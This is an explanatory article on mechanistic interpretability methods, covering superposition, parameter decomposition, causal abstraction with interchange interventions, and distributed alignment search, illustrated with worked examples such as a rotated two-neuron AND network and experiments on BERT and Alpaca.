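# Finding mechanisms in neural networks that have no separable parts: causal abstraction and parameter decomposition

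## Why a network's working parts may not be its neurons, heads or layers

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers computed between input and output, and try to break the computation into mechanisms, meaning parts that each play one role, such as recalling a fact or keeping track of an open bracket. Training doesn't require a network to keep each role inside one of its built-in parts, such as a neuron, attention head or layer, and trained networks often seem to spread a role over many of them. Two families of methods look for mechanisms that cross these boundaries. Causal abstraction tests whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm. Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into pieces, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

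### The parts that engineers build

A neural network does arithmetic on lists of numbers, called vectors. At each step it multiplies a vector by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers set during training, and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The vectors are called activations, and they change with the input while the weights stay the same. A neuron is one entry of an activation vector at a point where the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

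Current language models are transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a small one with four layers and 67 million weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, through the layers for each token. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block contains six heads, each of which computes how much the current token should draw on each earlier one and copies information across in that proportion. The other block, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately, expanding its vector to 3,072 neurons and then reducing the result to 768 numbers. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, so the stream is always the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the blocks so far. After the last layer, the model converts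 the final vector into a probability for each of 50,277 possible next tokens.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the concept "blue" to illustrate what finding a mechanism in a single neuron would require. The neuron's activation should be large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing the activation should push the model's output towards or away from blue things. The second, causal condition matters most, because a neuron may track blueness perfectly while nothing later in the network depends on it. Whole heads sometimes pass a similar test. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it, so that after "A B C A B" the model predicts "C".

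### Patterns in place of single units

The idea that such neat cases may be the exception predates modern networks. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted a local representation, which gives each thing its own unit, with a distributed one, in which each thing is a pattern of activity over many units and each unit belongs to many patterns. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. In a local scheme, learning changes the chimpanzee unit's connections but not the gorilla unit's. In a distributed scheme, it changes the connections of every unit active in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's answers about gorillas shift too. This is useful generalization, but because each connection helps to store many patterns, the fact about onions has no single location in the network.

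Hinton and colleagues expected separate modules for, say, mental images and sentence structure, with distributed patterns inside each module. But the boundaries between modules are hard to guess in advance. Training specifies the inputs and the desired outputs, but as Smolensky observed in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, it never prescribes values for the hidden units in between.

Smolensky also described distributed patterns as linear combinations of units, which means they are directions in the space of activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example, a network with two hidden neurons that computes "x₁ and x₂" for two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Its weight matrix rotates the input vector by 20 degrees. The network then adds the two neurons' activations, subtracts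 1.8, and outputs "true" if the result is above zero.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Every answer is right, but neither neuron holds x₁ or x₂, because both inputs affect both neurons. We can plot the two activations as a point, with neuron 1 on the horizontal axis and neuron 2 on the vertical. These axes are a basis, a set of directions along which to measure the point. If we rotate the axes by 20 degrees, the coordinate along the first new axis is 0.94 times neuron 1 plus 0.34 times neuron 2. Its values down the table are 0, 1, 0, 1, which is exactly x₁. The coordinate along the second new axis, at right angles to the first, is x₂. The rotation keeps all lengths and angles and loses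 no information. Each new axis is a one-dimensional subspace, but in a space of 768 dimensions a subspace could also be a plane or have fifty dimensions. A researcher who inspected only single neurons would wrongly conclude that this network never separates its two inputs.

The point is stronger for the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) noted that one could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Its 768 coordinates therefore have no particular meaning. MLP neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately, which makes the network's concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons.

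A network's working parts often do not line up with its neurons. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study that found neurons in vision models no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and a 2020 study that found each neuron in a small language model responded to 3.6 recognizable patterns on average. Researchers call neurons that respond to several patterns polysemantic.

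### More features than dimensions

Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic neurons. A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, and superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Rotating the axes cannot give every feature its own axis. In a plane, for example, at most two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third feature must overlap with at least one of the others.

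Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained a small network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, and varied how often each feature was zero. When features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

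Superposition is worthwhile only if features that interfere with each other are rarely present together. Consider five feature directions arranged in a regular pentagon. When one feature is present with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along its two neighbours, and −0.81 along the two far directions. ReLU removes the negative readings, and subtracting 0.31 beforehand removes the false readings at the neighbours but also reduces the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes this trade-off more generally, noting that the nonlinear step suppresses small interference and shrinks the real values. When two features that are not neighbours are present together, the reading along each falls to 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the subtraction and ReLU, the output is positive for the absent feature and zero for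 the two that are present.

A space of n dimensions holds at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) shows by counting that if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which neurons took on several roles even though the network had enough neurons to give each role its own. They also list representations that single directions describe badly, so a method that can find only directions in activation space will probably miss some representations.

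### Computations that share neurons, heads and layers

Storing many features in a small space is one matter and computing with them is another. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 separate functions, one for each input feature. It could have given one neuron to each of the first 50 functions and ignored the others. Instead it learned to use its neurons jointly, and did better than that. In a second network they divided the 50 neurons between two layers, 25 in each, and the network learned functions that ran through both. No neuron in these networks belongs to one function, and in the second no layer does either. (Braun and colleagues call this compressed computation, because they could not settle whether it relies on rare features in the way that superposition does.)

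Attention heads can share work for a simpler reason, which is that an attention block passes only the sum of its heads' outputs to later layers. Two heads that attend to the same word and each contribute half of a message have the same effect as one head that contributes all of it. According to Barez and colleagues' account of recent work, even induction heads take part in computations that extend well beyond the individual head. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the attention weights of their small model, the pieces they found typically spanned several heads.

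### Weights, rank-one pieces and ablation

So far we have looked for directions in activations, but we can also look for mechanisms in the weights. The two-neuron network shows how these views connect. Its weight matrix is the sum of two simpler matrices. One multiplies the direction (0.94, 0.34) by the amount of x₁ in the input, and the other multiplies (−0.34, 0.94) by the amount of x₂. Each is a rank-one matrix, which can be written as an outer product u vᵀ. Its output always lies along the direction u and depends only on the input's component along the direction v. A matrix may split into more rank-one pieces than it has rows. For example, the matrix behind the pentagon has two rows and splits naturally into five pieces, one for each feature.

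The standard way to check whether a piece matters is ablation, which means removing or shrinking the piece and seeing whether the output changes. Removing the piece that reads x₂ leaves the score at −0.52 on the input (1, 0), because x₂ is 0. On (1, 1), the score falls from 0.08 to −0.52 and the answer flips. Setting neuron 1 to zero is much less selective. It moves the score from −0.52 to −1.46 on (1, 0) and from −1.20 to −0.86 on (0, 1), so it disturbs the effects of both variables. The rank-one pieces are better candidates for mechanisms here, although none of them is a neuron.

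A language model outputs a probability distribution over next tokens, so we need a way to measure how much that distribution changes when the model is altered. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives token i probability p(i) and the altered model gives it q(i), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(i) × log(p(i)/q(i)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as the altered model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the original. Suppose a model completes "the sky is" with "blue" at probability 0.9 and "grey" at 0.1. An ablation that shifts these to 0.89 and 0.11 gives a divergence of about 0.0005, using natural logarithms, and one that shifts them to 0.6 and 0.4 gives about 0.23.

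### Two routes

For several years the most popular answer to superposition has been to learn a large dictionary of directions. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary much larger than the vector's dimension. It learns the dictionary by minimizing the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the coefficients. A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation, using a few active features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Both methods have found many interpretable features, but researchers have criticized them on several grounds. The reconstructions are imperfect. Barez and colleagues cite an 18-layer model that kept the same top prediction on only about half of prompts when transcoders that write to several layers replaced all its MLP blocks. Larger dictionaries also split features, so that one for "bank" becomes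 one for investment banks and another for river banks, with no obvious place to stop. A dictionary also doesn't explain the geometric relations between its features. Braun and colleagues mention an "Einstein" feature that points in a similar direction to features for physics and for German things, and they suspect that the network applies the same physics-related computations to everything in the physics direction. Bushnaq and colleagues object that a transcoder is a different function from the layer it imitates, which makes it hard to relate the transcoder's features to the network's weights or to know which weights to edit.

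In causal abstraction, a researcher still studies activations but starts with a hypothesis, written as a small algorithm with named variables. The researcher looks for the activation subspace that carries each variable, then tests the match with interchange interventions, which replace part of the network's internal state on one input with the same part from another input. Parameter decomposition doesn't require a hypothesized algorithm. It looks for parameter components, which are vectors in the space of all the weights that add up to the network's weights. Braun and colleagues use the example of the fact that the sky is blue. The network may store this fact with neurons scattered over several layers, yet a single vector in weight space could hold it. Removing that vector should change the output when the input calls for the fact and make no difference otherwise.

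Testing whether either method can find a mechanism spread across many parts of a network is easier in a toy network, where the designers often know the answer. Nobody has such an answer for a language model, and predictive accuracy is a poor substitute. Braun and colleagues point out that a neuron-by-neuron account predicts a network's behaviour perfectly but fails to show how the network is organized. Bushnaq and colleagues also concede that, outside toy networks, it is an open question whether "true" mechanisms exist.

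## Testing a proposed algorithm by swapping internal states

A network and a proposed algorithm can reach the same answers by different steps, so causal abstraction also compares how their answers change when a researcher alters their internal states.

### The formal definition

Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model, which consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule that computes each variable from the ones before it. For the AND task, the inputs P and Q are each true or false, V₁ copies P, V₂ copies Q, and the output is "V₁ and V₂". The network is also a causal model, at a lower level. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and its rules are the multiplications and nonlinear functions that connect them.

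An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the variable's own rule, and lets the rest of the model run as usual. For example, the AND algorithm outputs "false" when P is false and Q is true. If we then set V₁ to true, the output becomes "true".

An alignment map connects the two models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, define it as a division of the network's variables into groups that don't overlap, with one group for each high-level variable and one for everything the algorithm ignores. Each group except the ignored one comes with a function that converts its activations into a value of the high-level variable. Together these functions give a translation τ from states of the network to states of the algorithm, and a translation ω from interventions on whole groups to interventions on high-level variables. The algorithm A is a constructive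 causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(N with i, run on x) = A with ω(i), run on τ(x).

On the left, we intervene on the network and then translate the resulting state. On the right, we translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. Both must give the same value for every variable.

In an interchange intervention, we run the network on a source input, record the state of one group of neurons, and then run the network on a base input with that group held at the recorded state. In the algorithm, we give the corresponding variable the value it has on the source. We use recorded states because most numbers we could assign to a neuron have no clear meaning for the algorithm. The source input determines what a recorded state means, so we don't have to write down the translation function for an intermediate variable. (If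 two sources produce the same state but different values of the variable, the alignment has already failed.) *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, gives another reason to use real inputs, which is that each part only takes values it would actually take. Adding noise or inserting a constant does not guarantee this.

Exact abstraction either holds or doesn't, so researchers usually report a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a variable V and a set D of base–source pairs (b, s), it is

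IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[output of N on b, with V's group set from s = output of A on b, with V set from s],

where the sum runs over all pairs in D and 1[…] counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. When base and source are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand as an example of complete success. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or both differ. The algorithm computes Y₁, whether the left pair matches, and Y₂, whether the right pair matches, and outputs whether Y₁ equals Y₂. Four hidden neurons carry Y₁ and another four carry Y₂. For example, the base input could be two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, for which the answer is "false", and the source input a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. Copying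 the values of the four Y₂ neurons from source to base makes the network behave as if the right pair matched, so its answer changes to "true", as does the algorithm's when Y₂ is swapped. With three shapes there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 base–source pairs for each variable and 531,441 ways to swap both variables from separate sources. Their code confirms that the network's output matches the algorithm's in every case.

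### A correct network that fails neuron by neuron

Geiger and colleagues devised a two-neuron AND network that answers every input correctly but fails the swap test under the obvious alignment, which assigns V₁ to neuron 1 and V₂ to neuron 2. The network adds h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20° to h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20° and answers "true" if the total exceeds 1.8. The table gives the network's score when neuron 1 takes its value from the source and neuron 2 keeps its value from the base.

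| Base (x₁, x₂) | Source (0, 0) | Source (1, 0) | Source (0, 1) | Source (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −1.80 | −0.86 | −2.14 | −1.20 |
| (1, 0) | −1.46 | −0.52 | −1.80 | −0.86 |
| (0, 1) | −0.86 | 0.08 | −1.20 | **−0.26** |
| (1, 1) | −0.52 | 0.42 | −0.86 | 0.08 |

The diagonal entries are the network's ordinary scores, because base and source are the same there. The failure is the entry in bold, with base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). In the algorithm, the swap makes V₁ true and V₂ is already true, so the answer is "true". In the network, the swap moves neuron 1 from −0.34 to 0.60 while neuron 2 stays at 0.94. The score is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer is "false".

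The two neurons normally compensate for each other. On the input (1, 1), x₂ lowers neuron 1 by 0.34 and x₁ raises neuron 2 by the same amount. The swap inserts the lowered value of neuron 1 without the raised value of neuron 2, a combination that no input produces. This one counterexample shows that the algorithm is not a constructive abstraction of the network under this alignment. The alignment is at fault, since the same algorithm passes every swap once we rotate the axes by 20 degrees.

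Reading information out of the neurons would not have exposed the problem. Neuron 1 is at least 0.60 whenever x₁ is 1 and at most 0 whenever x₁ is 0, so a threshold of 0.5 recovers x₁ without error.

### What the score depends on

Only one of the sixteen swaps in the table goes wrong, which gives neuron 1 an IIA of 94 per cent. But a network that always output "false" would score 75 per cent, because the algorithm's answer after the swap is "false" in twelve of the sixteen cases. A neuron with no effect on the output would also score 75 per cent, because the swap should change the answer in only four cases. On those four cases alone, neuron 1 scores 75 per cent and the neuron with no effect scores zero. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what an irrelevant part of the network would score on the same pairs.

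The choice of base and source inputs also determines which hypotheses the test can distinguish. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question about the colour of coconuts, with options labelled X, C, P and A, where C is correct. Suppose this is the base, and the source is a question with options labelled K, B, Q and D, where D is correct. If the swapped state carries the position of the correct option, the network should now answer A, the last label in the base. If it carries the label, the network should answer D. If both questions had used the labels A to D in the usual order, both hypotheses would predict D, and adding more such pairs would not help to distinguish them. *MIB* includes counterfactual questions with new labels and others with a new order. It also fixes the counterfactual for every input, on the grounds that this choice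 largely defines the task.

Some pairs of inputs can't distinguish two proposed algorithms because both happen to predict the same output after the swap. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers X, Y and Z between 1 and 10. The model might add X and Y first, or Y and Z first. Suppose the base input is 5 + 1 + 6 and the source input is 2 + 7 + 3. Copying X + Y from the source gives 9 + 6 = 15, and copying Y + Z gives 5 + 10 = 15, so this pair can't show which order the model uses. If the source ends in 4 instead of 3, the predictions are 15 and 16.

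Muratore and Mathis point out that the only part of the algorithm that IIA uses is its output after a swap. Two algorithms that give the same outputs on all the tested swaps get the same score, however different their inner steps are. Their method therefore doesn't use an algorithm. The researcher supplies a list of possible answers and a rule for which answer should follow a swap, and the method pairs prompts at random. On the MIB benchmark, it performed about as well as a method trained on the outputs of a complete algorithm with the same data and training budget. So a high IIA is better evidence about the swapped variable than about the algorithm's other steps.

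Even a hypothesis that doesn't explain how the network computes its answer can score perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues tested a model of the addition network whose only intermediate variable was the full sum, X + Y + Z. It had an IIA of 100 per cent at every layer, because the part of the state they swapped was large enough to determine the final answer. They call this the trivial model because it leaves the network a black box.

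### Algorithms that fit only some inputs

Tests on trained networks often give intermediate success rates. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a rate of, say, 70 per cent means that the algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading, a question that arose at most layers of their addition network. They tested seven hypotheses, in which the intermediate variable was one of the three numbers, one of the three pairwise sums, or the full sum. For each hypothesis, they used distributed alignment search to find a 256-dimensional subspace that carried the variable. They could locate X, Y and Z separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum fitted at layer 11. Between those layers, every hypothesis except the trivial one was partly accurate. X + Y did better than the other pairwise sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine X and Y before it has access to Z.

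They concluded that, at a given layer, the network represents different quantities for different inputs. A combined causal model captures this by dividing the inputs into sets and assigning an algorithm to each. It assigns the trivial model to inputs that no informative algorithm explains. The strength of the hypothesis is the share of inputs assigned to informative algorithms, and a stronger hypothesis usually has a lower IIA.

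Pîslar and colleagues found the division by swapping states between every two inputs in both directions. For each algorithm, they gave each pair a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether neither, one or both of its swaps succeeded. A greedy search then built a set of inputs for each algorithm, starting with those that swapped successfully with the most others and adding more as long as the average weight within the set stayed above a chosen threshold. They assigned the largest set to its algorithm and repeated the search on the remaining inputs.

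At layer 7 of the addition network, combinations covered more inputs than single algorithms at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but had no advantage at 0.8. The clearest figures come from a version of GPT-2 small trained on 64 logical expressions, such as "not (X and not Y)". At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while one combination covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. The 88 per cent combination joined a model that carries the operator in front of X with one that carries the value of X after applying all of its operators.

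Part of this gain is automatic, because the search selects inputs using the same swaps that determine the score, and each additional algorithm gives it more to select from. Swaps between inputs in different sets don't count toward the score.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, test one algorithm at a time, looking for the inputs on which it works. They first discard inputs that the network gets wrong, so that failed swaps are not due to the network's own errors on the task. They then draw a graph in which each point is an input, and a line joins two inputs if the swaps succeed in both directions for every variable. In a clique, a set in which every pair of points is joined, the inputs are interchangeable and the algorithm fits perfectly. Finding the largest clique is computationally intractable in general, so they grow sets greedily from the ten best-connected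 inputs and accept a set if it has at least 98 per cent of the possible lines. They remove this "bucket" from the graph and can repeat the search on what remains. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket inputs outside the graph belong to, to check that the division is not an accident of the sample.

Li and colleagues' simplest test used GPT-2 small, trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is a comparison between two tokens and is true half the time. The formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)" always gives the same answer, so the network's accuracy of 99.7 per cent doesn't show which formula it follows. They started with a deliberately crude hypothesis, that a certain state at layer 7 carries the final answer, and measured an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The inputs fell into two groups, depending on whether "o₁ and o₂" was true. When it is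 false, the answer is o₃, so a state that carries only o₃ looks as if it carries the answer. A direct search confirmed that o₃ was located there. The measured IIA is also close to the 0.81 that a state carrying exactly o₃ would score on random pairs.

Li and colleagues next treated "o₁ and o₂" as a separate variable and found a state that carried it almost perfectly. They also found a weaker match at an earlier layer, and bucketing it separated out o₁. They conclude that the network computes "o₁ and o₂" and then combines the result with o₃. They do not report searching for a state that carries "o₁ or o₃", so their evidence against the other formula is indirect.

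In larger models the procedure can show which inputs a hypothesis fails on. Li and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct prompts with ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question such as who filled the cup. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer through the position of the relevant statement in the list. They swapped the whole residual stream vector at the last token of layer 15. Among 512 prompts, only 24 per cent of the possible lines were present. The good bucket contained mainly questions about the first three statements and the last one, while questions about the six in between fell into the other bucket. A classifier that used only the statement's position selected new inputs on which IIA was 90 per cent and 81 per cent of the possible lines were present. The share of lines is lower because a line needs two successful swaps. A classifier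 that used features from a sparse autoencoder reached 98 and 97 per cent. Swaps between different positions should change the answer, so these scores support the hypothesis on part of the inputs.

Li and colleagues' results on factual recall are weaker than they look. They tested a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B meant to carry the language spoken in a city, separately from facts such as its continent. The overall IIA was 14.3 per cent, and about 10 per cent of the possible lines were present. IIA was around 98 per cent within each of two groups, English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities. But swapping the language between two cities in the same group should leave the answer unchanged, so a subspace with no effect would also pass that test. Li and colleagues themselves interpret the result as a failure of the subspace, since swaps between languages mostly fail.

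### Statistical guarantees

Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of swaps. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over two distributions that the researcher must state, one of inputs and one of interventions, and calculates bounds for it. If the number of random swaps n is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the true average is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. A margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence requires about 18,400 swaps. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher checks the score during the test and stops when it looks good.

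Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which are ranges that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. A simple version widens the Hoeffding range to allow for repeated checking. A more efficient version works like a series of bets against each possible value m of the true average. The capital starts at 1, and each test multiplies it by 1 + λ(y − m), where y is the new result and λ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent. The 95 per cent range therefore contains the values of m for which the capital has never reached 20. This range shrinks quickly when most tests have the same result.

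In Asiaee's main experiment, the original network recognized handwritten digits, and smaller versions of it served as the high-level causal model. Each smaller version had 256 units in one hidden layer, where the original had 512. A test swapped the value of each of these 256 units between two images with a fixed probability, then compared the smaller network's predictions with the original's.

| Method of shrinking the layer | IIA, swap probability 0.1 | Tests to certify 0.90 (Hoeffding) | Tests to certify 0.90 (betting) | IIA, swap probability 0.5 |
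|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merge units by learned maps | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 | 0.521 |

Betting reduced the number of tests by a factor of 13 to 18, but the swap probability affected the conclusion far more. With that probability at 0.5, no method came near the 0.90 threshold, even though the networks were the same. Asiaee also tried testing mostly swaps that seemed likely to fail and weighting the results to correct for the bias. For the method that keeps the units that vary most, this roughly doubled the number of tests needed to certify 0.90.

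Asiaee stresses that these guarantees apply to the estimate, not to the choice of abstraction. In the AND network, for example, the true IIA of neuron 1 is 0.94 if all sixteen pairs are equally likely. With enough random swaps, we could certify a score above 0.90 even though a single pair refutes the alignment.

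## Learning which directions carry a variable

The AND network failed the swap test because we swapped single neurons while its two variables lay along other directions. We could read the right rotation off that network's weights, but nobody can do that for a layer with thousands of dimensions. Geiger and colleagues therefore proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent.

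### How DAS works

DAS takes a base input b, a source input s and a variable V from the proposed algorithm. One training step goes like this:

1. Run the network on both inputs and record the activation vectors at a chosen place, h_b and h_s.
2. Multiply both vectors by an orthogonal matrix R, which rotates them. The first k coordinates of the rotated vectors belong to V.
3. Overwrite those k coordinates of the base vector with the source's values and keep the others.
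4. Multiply by Rᵀ, which undoes the rotation, put the result back into the network and finish the run on the base input.
5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer when V takes its value from the source, and adjust R to bring the two closer.

If P is the matrix that keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero, the new activation vector is

h* = Rᵀ[(I − P) R h_b + P R h_s] = h_b + Rᵀ P R (h_s − h_b).

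The second form shows that the swap adds to the base vector only the part of the difference that lies in V's subspace. The loss is

L(R) = Σ CE(N on b with h set to h*, A on b with V set from s),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm, and the sum runs over the base–source pairs. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's answer. IIA would not work as a loss, because it changes only when an answer flips and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow.

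Training changes only R and leaves the network's weights fixed. If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, and one step can swap several blocks from different sources.

The researcher still has to choose the algorithm, the layer, the token position and the subspace size k, and each new combination needs another training run. Larger rotations also take more compute to learn. A full rotation of a 512-dimensional vector has about 260,000 entries, and one covering all the token vectors in a layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, would have 15.4 billion. A researcher studying one variable can learn only its k directions, which takes 1,024 numbers when k is 2 and the vector has 512 dimensions.

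### The AND network repaired

The failed swap had base (0, 1) and source (1, 1). The two neurons' values are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base and (0.60, 1.28) on the source. Rotating these vectors by −20° recovers the inputs, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The first coordinate carries V₁, so we copy the source's 1 into the base and get (1, 1). Rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28), the score is 0.08, and the network now outputs "true", as the algorithm does.

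The other fifteen swaps succeed too, because the vector we put back is always one that the network produces on some ordinary input.

In two dimensions, learning R means learning one angle, and the sixteen swaps don't determine it exactly. Any whole number of degrees from 14 to 23 also gives an IIA of 100 per cent, because the output is only "true" or "false" and a slightly wrong direction still produces the right answers. A perfect score therefore locates a variable's direction only approximately.

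### Equality and entailment

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network trained for the equality task, in which the correct answer is "yes" if two pairs of objects both match or both differ, and "no" otherwise. The three-layer network received each object as a random vector and always answered correctly, even for objects absent from its training data. The proposed algorithm again checked each pair separately and compared the results.

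In the first layer, which has 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 100 per cent with eight coordinates for each variable and 97 per cent with two. Groups of whole neurons did much worse. The best block of adjacent neurons reached 60 per cent, and replacing the learned rotation with the nearest one-neuron-per-axis alignment gave 73 per cent. In the third layer DAS fell to about 50 per cent, as we would expect if the network has merged the two comparisons into an answer by then.

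The second network was a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The two sentences differ in one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction, so "not playing instruments" entails "not playing sitars", but people who are not playing sitars may still be playing other instruments. The proposed algorithm has one variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails its replacement in the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. Geiger and colleagues searched for both variables in the vector of a special token at the start of the input, from which BERT makes its final classification. At layer 9, with 256 of the 768 dimensions for each variable, IIA was again 100 per cent, while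 the nearest alignment to whole neurons scored 51 per cent.

These results are the best of three training runs, measured on the pairs that DAS trained on. They don't establish what the two subspaces contain. A subspace that holds the words "taxi" and "car" would pass the swap test for entailment just as well as one that holds the fact that the first entails the second, because the swap copies both words from the source and later layers can work out their relation.

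To distinguish the two cases, Geiger and colleagues kept the first rotation fixed and learned a second one within the resulting subspace. They used the second rotation to look for a subspace half the size that carried the identity of a single word or object. They trained it on examples from a different algorithm whose variable is that identity.

| Subspace found by the first rotation | Identity sought inside it | IIA |
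|---|---|---|
| Whether the left pair matches | First object | 0.50–0.51 |
| Whether one word entails the other | One of the words | 0.97–0.98 |

The entailment subspace split almost perfectly into word identities, so layer 9 appears to store the two words for later layers to compare. The equality subspace did not split this way, which suggests that the first layer had already computed the relation and discarded the objects.

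This matters if we want to call the subspace a mechanism. We could get the same perfect IIA where a network computes entailment or where it only stores the information needed to compute it, and someone who wanted to change how BERT judges entailment would need to know which. The second test also has limits. Failing to find one object's identity doesn't rule out every other way of storing it. The entailment result may also be somewhat inflated, because the researchers always copied in a word more general or more specific than the base's first word. A general word such as "animal" is probably the more general word in its own pair too, so a subspace that held only the relation could succeed on many of the same swaps.

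DAS took 502 seconds on the equality task, while trying 32 blocks of neurons took 31 seconds. But trying every possible set of 16 neurons out of 32 would take about 19 years at the speed of the block search.

### Boundless DAS and Alpaca

Subspace size is awkward to choose by hand, since a vector of 4,096 numbers allows 4,096 sizes. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made it a learned quantity. Their method, Boundless DAS, lines up the rotated coordinates and places movable boundaries between the blocks that belong to different variables. Coordinate i gets the weight

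M_j(i) = σ((i − b_j)/β) × σ((b_{j+1} − i)/β)

for variable j, where b_j and b_{j+1} are the boundaries of its block and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The swap then mixes base and source in proportion to these weights:

h* = Rᵀ[(1 − Σ M_j) ∘ R h_b + Σ M_j ∘ R h_{s_j}],

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and s_j is the source for variable j.

The temperature β controls how sharp the boundaries are. Suppose a block runs from 0 to 100. At β = 10, coordinate 90 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 110 has 0.27, so a small shift in the boundary makes a small change in the output, and gradient descent can adjust the boundary. At β = 1, the same two weights are almost exactly 1 and 0. Training lowers β gradually, and the final test rounds every weight to 0 or 1.

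Wu and colleagues used the method on Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford with 7 billion weights. They prompted it to answer "yes" if an item's price lay between two given amounts and "no" otherwise. For a range of $1.30 to $8.55, for example, the correct answer is "yes" at $3.50 and "no" at $9.50. Alpaca was right 85 per cent of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that solve the task perfectly, at seven layers and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt.

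| Variable in the algorithm | IIA with a random rotation | Highest IIA after training |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range itself | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The evidence favours the two algorithms that check the limits. These are compatible, because the first just leaves out one of the second's variables. Alpaca must use the range somewhere, but the search started only after the tokens that state it. The low score for the range itself therefore shows only that the later tokens don't carry the range in a form that a swap can replace. This is consistent with Alpaca having already turned the range into yes-or-no comparisons.

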